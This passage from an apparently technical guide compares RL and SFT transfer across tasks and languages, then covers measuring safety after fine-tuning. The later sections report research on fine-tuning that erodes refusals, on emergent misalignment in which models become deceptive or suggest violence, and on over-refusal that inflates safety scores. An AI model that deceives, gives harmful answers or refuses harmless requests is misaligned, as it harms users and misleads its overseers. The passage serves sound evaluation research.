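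### Who wrote the answers

In RL, unlike in ordinary SFT, the model writes its own answers, and training usually makes bad answers less likely as well as making good ones more likely. An experiment that compares only RL and SFT can't show which of these differences affects transfer.

A third method can separate them. In on-policy SFT, the model answers each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest exactly as in SFT. This is closer to RL than it may sound. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the simplest RL update follows

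$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. Wrong answers contribute nothing, so the update amounts to an SFT step on the model's own right answers. GRPO, the RL algorithm in most of these studies, also compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so wrong answers push in the other direction.

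In their 2025 preprint, Huan and colleagues credited RL with the better transfer. In the 2026 conference version, they added ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, and identified on-policy training as the key mechanism, "regardless of whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning". Cheng and colleagues cite *Retaining by Doing*, which also names on-policy data as a major reason why RL forgets less. This distinction is useful to developers because on-policy SFT might keep much of the benefit without the other parts of RL.

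One reason to expect such an effect is that a model's own answers are already fairly probable, so making them more probable takes only a small change. A teacher's answers may contain wording and habits that the model would almost never produce, and learning them moves it further from its base. (An earlier section covers divergence from the base as a mechanism.)

Cheng and colleagues give a more specific account. In their simplified model of reasoning, the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $S$ be the strategies that the training problems support most, $M$ those that work on a held-out problem, and $\pi_0$ the base model's probabilities. After RL, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

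$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

RL thus keeps every strategy in $S$, in the base model's original proportions, while SFT keeps only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated most. Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A and B both work on the training problems, and the teacher always uses B. The chance of picking the right strategy on a new problem is then:

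| Strategy that the new problem needs | Base | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

RL does better than SFT if the new problem requires A, and SFT does better if it requires B. If the problem requires C, both methods lose what the base model could do. Real models don't reach these extremes, and the proof relies on strong assumptions about how the model represents problems. But the account is consistent with both losses after RL and good transfer after SFT when the teacher suits the student. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more than Qwen after SFT because the teacher, Qwen3-32B, is from the Qwen family.

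They also classified the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it, which fits the idea that RL concentrates the model on fewer strategies. About 13% of the RL model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may have been new or just rare in the base model.

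Ren and colleagues' results show a limit to the on-policy explanation. Their SFT data came from another model, yet their SFT copy improved on every held-out test in the table. Training on another model's answers may make losses more likely, but it evidently doesn't always cause them.

Comparisons of RL and SFT can easily confuse the amount of data with its source. In each of 200 steps, Cheng and colleagues' RL run generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million answers. Their SFT run processed about 60,000. If half the RL answers were right, the RL run produced more than 13 times as many right answers as the SFT run processed. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that giving SFT as many right answers as RL greatly improved its generalisation, as did replacing data from a single larger model with a carefully chosen mixture.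 An on-policy experiment should therefore vary the source of the right answers while keeping their number equal.

### The evidence across languages

Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast in public models. On MATH500, the SFT models got worse on average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while the RL models improved. The RL models also had higher average MTIs than the SFT models, except for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an SFT model with a comparable average that was trained on a very large amount of good data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't be compared fairly because their starting models, data and settings differ. Their own runs on 1,000 English problems, described earlier, showed the same contrast in those three languages, but English also gained more from RL than from SFT.

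Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with both methods on school mathematics problems in English, Chinese or German, then tested it in ten languages on MGSM. These are the changes in points, calculated from their scores:

| Training language | SFT: training language | SFT: nine others | RL: training language | RL: nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | +14.8 | +22.4 | +31.8 |
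| Chinese | +10.4 | +15.6 | +28.0 | +34.9 |
| German | +24.0 | +13.5 | +47.0 | +39.0 |

RL was far ahead of SFT in the other languages, but it was equally far ahead in English, the training language, where SFT barely improved the model. The table therefore shows that RL taught more mathematics, not that a larger part of what it taught carried over. SFT would score higher on MTI, about 136 to 15, but this is because its gain in English is so close to zero, and it isn't good evidence that SFT transfers better.

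The training data may have held SFT back here. The problems were translations from GSM8K, which comes with short solutions written by people, rather like the human solutions that did badly for Ren and colleagues. The methods were closer on MMath500, a harder test for which Huang and colleagues trained on a different set of 45,000 examples per language. After training on English, the results were:

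| Test language | Base (%) | SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| French | 27.2 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| German | 16.3 | 56.0 | 50.9 |
| Spanish | 36.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Chinese | 38.9 | 33.6 | 53.7 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 18.1 | 54.2 |

This comparison is more informative because the English gains are similar. SFT matched or beat RL in the other three European languages, and RL's higher average comes entirely from English, Chinese and Japanese. In Japanese, SFT gained less than a point, while RL gained 37. This gap might reflect failed reasoning, replies in the wrong language or unreadable answers. Checking the SFT model's Japanese outputs would show which.

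Combining SFT and RL has given inconsistent results. Huang and colleagues' model scored 52.6% on MGSM after SFT followed by RL on the German data, compared with 71.5% after RL alone. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) studied models that read both images and text. RL alone transferred slightly worse to text benchmarks than SFT did, while RL after SFT matched or exceeded SFT. Neither method was clearly better across domains.

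### Why Harmon and colleagues found little difference

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the models they were trained from. For reasoning models, they reported RL and SFT results together because forgetting and backward transfer looked similar under both. Reasoning training that started from models that had only been pretrained greatly improved mathematics and logic and generally caused little forgetting, except on questions about culture and general knowledge.

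These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Huan and colleagues found that SFT reduced performance most on instruction-following and on tests that require short answers. Harmon and colleagues tested mostly knowledge, language, logic and mathematics, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. A model that has learned to reason before every answer can keep its score on their tests and still fail to follow a formatting instruction.

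Their finding is also approximate. They call any forgetting between 10% and 20% of questions moderate, so two methods in that category could differ by several points. The public models they compared had different parent models and data, which can hide a real effect of the method as easily as they can create a false one. For models trained heavily from an instruction-tuned parent, Harmon and colleagues found mixed results that no single factor explained, and they call for better-controlled studies.

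### What a fair comparison holds equal

In addition to the settings listed earlier for any before-and-after comparison, a comparison of two training methods should use the same training problems for both and include at least a few held-out tests that score the options directly. It also needs more than one base model, because Qwen and Gemma reacted so differently to the same RL training.

Fair learning rates are harder to choose. Cheng and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and Huang and colleagues used one 20 times higher. A high rate can increase forgetting, so the higher rates may explain some of SFT's losses. Equal rates wouldn't be fair either, since the two methods produce updates of different size and reliability. Evaluators can try several rates for each method and pick the best using validation tests that aren't part of the final comparison.

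Compute is not a neutral basis for comparing SFT and RL. For the same number of updates, RL can use far more compute because it has to generate answers. But counting only that compute leaves out what the teacher used to write the SFT solutions. It is best to report the number of updates, the number of correct answers used, and the total compute, including the teacher's.

When comparing training methods, it matters most that their gains on the trained task are equal, because a method that has taught the model little has had less opportunity to do damage. One easy benchmark isn't enough to show that the gains are equal. In Cheng and colleagues' Qwen runs, SFT and RL finished within half a point of each other on MATH500 but 30 points apart on AIME 2024. Huan and colleagues' two runs were close on both tests, which is a strength of their design.

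Cheng and colleagues' Gemma runs come close to a matched comparison of SFT and RL. Across four mathematics tests, scores rose by an average of 2.4 points after SFT and 2.2 after RL. On the 12 other tests outside safety, SFT lowered every score, by a median of about 21 points, while RL lowered eight and raised four, with a median loss of about one point. These results favour RL, but both mathematics gains were small, and unreadable answers probably exaggerate the SFT losses.

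When methods reach different final scores on the trained task, evaluators can compare saved checkpoints with similar gains on that task. Testing every checkpoint, rather than one matched pair, also shows whether scores under SFT dip and then recover. Each method also needs several training seeds.

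## Checking whether safety behaviour carries over

The before-and-after comparison used so far to test what a model can do also works for how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth and avoids toxic language. Developers usually train a model to behave this way before releasing it, and anyone who fine-tunes it needs to know whether it still does. The scores need different handling because a well-trained base model rarely misbehaves, and because judging whether an answer is harmful is harder than checking a number.

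### Ordinary fine-tuning and near-zero base rates

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave two chat models one pass through ordinary training data that anyone might use to make a model more helpful. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table counts the answers that scored 5, worked out from the published percentages:

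| Model and training data | Harmful answers, before → after | Change (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 18 → 105 | +26.3 | +483% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 1 → 53 | +15.8 | +5,200% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 2 → 40 | +11.5 | +1,900% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0 → 62 | +18.8 | undefined |

The last three rows have the same base model. It gave one, two or no harmful answers depending on the system prompt, the standing instruction that opens each conversation. As with other base scores near zero, this trivial difference dominates the relative change, so counts and point changes are the better measures here. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest rise in harmful answers and the smallest relative change. (No harmful answers out of 330 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.)

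Most later studies have also found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a Llama 3 model complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, they complied with 59.6% and 85.7%. Two other abilities the models had learned in training, including answering science questions, declined much less, so someone who tested only those abilities would have missed most of the change.

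How much safety a model loses varies from run to run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each, changing only the seed. The share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. But after four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

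When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning did far less damage. This fits the evidence in the previous section that on-policy training causes less forgetting.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning on the same data, possibly because OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that Qwen-3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of unsafe requests before fine-tuning on school mathematics and 8.5% afterwards. A base model that often gives harmful answers has more room to improve. *SafeTune* (2026) cites an audit of published fine-tuned models in which results differed between benchmarks within a single model family, so one safety test is weak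 evidence that safety has improved or worsened.

### Harmless requests belong in the test too

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests, as Fraser and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore need harmless requests as well, especially ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, for example, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. An invented example shows why both are necessary:

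| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 90 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned A | 97 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned B | 75 | 1 |

A now refuses almost half of the harmless requests, so its apparent improvement on harmful requests comes mostly from refusing more requests of every kind. B now answers more requests of every kind. *DataShield* (2026) describes a similar change after harmless fine-tuning, in which the models could still recognise harmful prompts but complied more often overall.

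Tests of honesty need to treat refusals differently from tests that use dangerous requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* counts a refusal as good behaviour when the request is dangerous, but leaves refusals out of tests of deception or invented facts because they contain no claim to check. A model could then improve its honesty score by refusing the questions it would have lied about, so the refusal rate has to appear next to the score.

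### Errors made by the judge

Most safety studies use another language model to judge the answers, and fine-tuning can change the answers in ways that the judge misclassifies. After Qwen-3-4B was fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, it often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter too. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, and the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* rightly treats this as a loss of capability that the judge misclassified as a loss of safety.

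The choice of judge and cut-off affects the measured rate of misalignment even when the answers make sense. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that they are accurate. The two judges in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with a human annotator averaged only about 0.6 across eight kinds of behaviour, though with just one annotator, some of that disagreement may come from the annotator's mistakes.

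The effect of judging errors is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

If 0.1% of the answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it is false alarms. Subtracting the base model's measured rate from the fine-tuned model's gives

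$$q_t-q_b=(s-f)(p_t-p_b)$$

Subtracting the base model's measured rate of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model's cancels the false alarms common to both, but the measured change is the true change multiplied by $s-f$, where $s$ is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English and 60% in Telugu, with no false alarms in either. If harmful answers rise from 0% to 20% in both languages, the measured rise is 19 points in English and 12 in Telugu, so the model would look safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more harmful answers in that language.

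The cancellation also requires the judge to make the same errors on both models, and the single-letter answers show that it may not. Evaluators can check this by having fluent speakers label a sample of each model's answers in each language.

### Training in one language and testing in others

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that training models in English to avoid toxic text transferred strongly to other languages. They trained several models to prefer the non-toxic text in each of 24,576 English pairs. They then gave the models about 1,000 provocative openings in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each opening. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

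Like pass@k, this measure needs only one hit among many samples, so rare behaviour is easier to detect. If every opening were equally risky, the fall from 46.8% to 3.9% would correspond to a fall in the rate per continuation from about 2.5% to 0.16%.

Li and colleagues traced the transfer to groups of neurons that respond to toxic prompts in several languages and become less active after the English training. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because the model's representations of those languages are less like its representations of English. The study could include only languages that its toxicity scorer supported, so it does not show whether toxicity also falls in languages with very few resources.

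Refusal transfers less reliably. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from versions of Llama that had lost most of their refusal behaviour. They trained these models to prefer refusals, using one or more of 12 European languages, and tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each. These are the percentages of harmful answers from the 70B model:

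| Training data | English | Polish | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 88.9 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| English (2,889 examples) | under 0.1 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| All twelve languages (34,668) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

English training removed most of the harmful answers in Slovenian, but the model still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the Slovenian requests, compared with 7.4% for Meta's original Llama. An English-only test would have shown almost none of this problem.

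The larger training sets' advantage may come partly from their number of examples. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since six times as many examples, none in Slovenian, still left 11.1%.

The smaller 8B model seems to contradict this result. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to just 2.1% of the Slovenian requests. However, the share of its answers in the language of the request dropped by nearly 40% in Slovenian, Slovak, Czech and German. A refusal in English protects a Slovenian speaker from the harmful answer, but the speaker may not understand why the model refused. The off-target rate is therefore as necessary here as for mathematics.

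Transfer between languages was also asymmetric. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After English training, 6.2% of its answers in Latvian were harmful, while after Latvian training, 35.0% of its answers in English were. English training also left fewer harmful answers in Latvian than Latvian training did (8.1%), and it likewise did better than training in the tested language for six of the other ten languages. This may be because the Llama model that wrote the refusals wrote better ones in English.

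The starting models could once refuse harmful requests, so the new training may have revived old behaviour as well as carrying new behaviour across languages. The safety test also had no harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

*LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that several studies attribute this kind of gap to thin coverage of low-resource languages in pretraining. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in these languages connect only weakly to a model's internal representation of harm in English. That evidence is correlational, but the weak connection would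 explain why a model that refuses a request in English might answer a translation of it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow task could produce misbehaviour far outside it, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o, for example, suggested violence as a way to make quick money. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

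Other researchers have since produced the effect with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama 70B model's share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave 360, 464 and 367 misaligned answers out of 1,344 to questions outside their training domain.

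That paper also measured how much fine-tuning raised the likelihood of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. For each model, this relative likelihood rose on nine of ten validation pairs. A measure like this can detect a change even if neither the base model nor the fine-tuned one ever writes the misaligned answer. But it depends on which answers the evaluators choose, and here the medical model had written them.

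*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code has had this effect only in versions specialised for coding. The paper's evaluation excludes answers within the training domain because they don't necessarily show broader misalignment. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice has learned its task if it gives a risky answer to "How do I make a quick buck?"

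The largest controlled comparison here is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the training domain. Its score is the rise in the rate of a misbehaviour divided by the largest rise possible. This is the formula for the share of remaining errors removed, applied to bad behaviour instead of right answers. When the base rate is zero, it is the same as the point change. These are some of the results, averaged over the datasets:

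| Model | Average shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 |

Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its shift in deception is close to Llama's. The models already deceived in 46–70% of cases before fine-tuning, so a shift of 0.425 means a rise of between 13 and 23 points.

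The benchmark scores only coherent answers, so the results for Qwen3-8B and Ministral after fine-tuning cover fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Each combination of model and dataset had just one training run.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the study trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These copies hardly changed, so the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the shift. However, odd but harmless data can also cause some misalignment. Gupta and colleagues found that 5.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 6% after training on insecure code would therefore be little evidence that the code's insecurity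 mattered.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model learned in pretraining. Others think the model picks up the intention behind the data, which would explain why training on insecure code did no harm when the code was presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards, so the starting model seems to matter as well as the data. Each explanation rests on different models and datasets, and nobody has tested them all under the same conditions.

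### Keeping capability and safety scores apart

It can be tempting to treat safety as one more benchmark and add it to the average. In this invented example, a fine-tuned model improves on three ordinary tests and gives four dangerous answers to 1,000 harmful requests, where its base model gave none:

| Test | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| Coding | 50.0 | 53.0 |
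| Science | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 66.3 | 70.2 |

The average rises by almost four points because each extra point in mathematics offsets ten dangerous answers. It would rise just as much if the four dangerous answers were working instructions for poisoning someone, which no developer would accept in exchange for better mathematics.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a similar result for Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, raised the model's accuracy on them from 42.1% to 87.3%. Out of 1,840 answers to unsafe requests, the number flagged as harmful also rose, from about 173 to 315. An average of accuracy and the share of safe answers would still have gone up, from 66.4% to 85.1%. Some of the extra flagged answers may be false alarms, because training on yes-or-no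 questions can also produce the very short replies that confuse the judge. Reading the 315 flagged answers would show how many are actually harmful, and how serious those are.

Averaging scores across safety categories has the same weakness. Qi and colleagues found that requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than other categories. Developers can instead set a limit for each serious kind of failure before training, and compare capability only among models that stay within every limit. They also need a limit on refusals of harmless requests, since otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to refuse everything.
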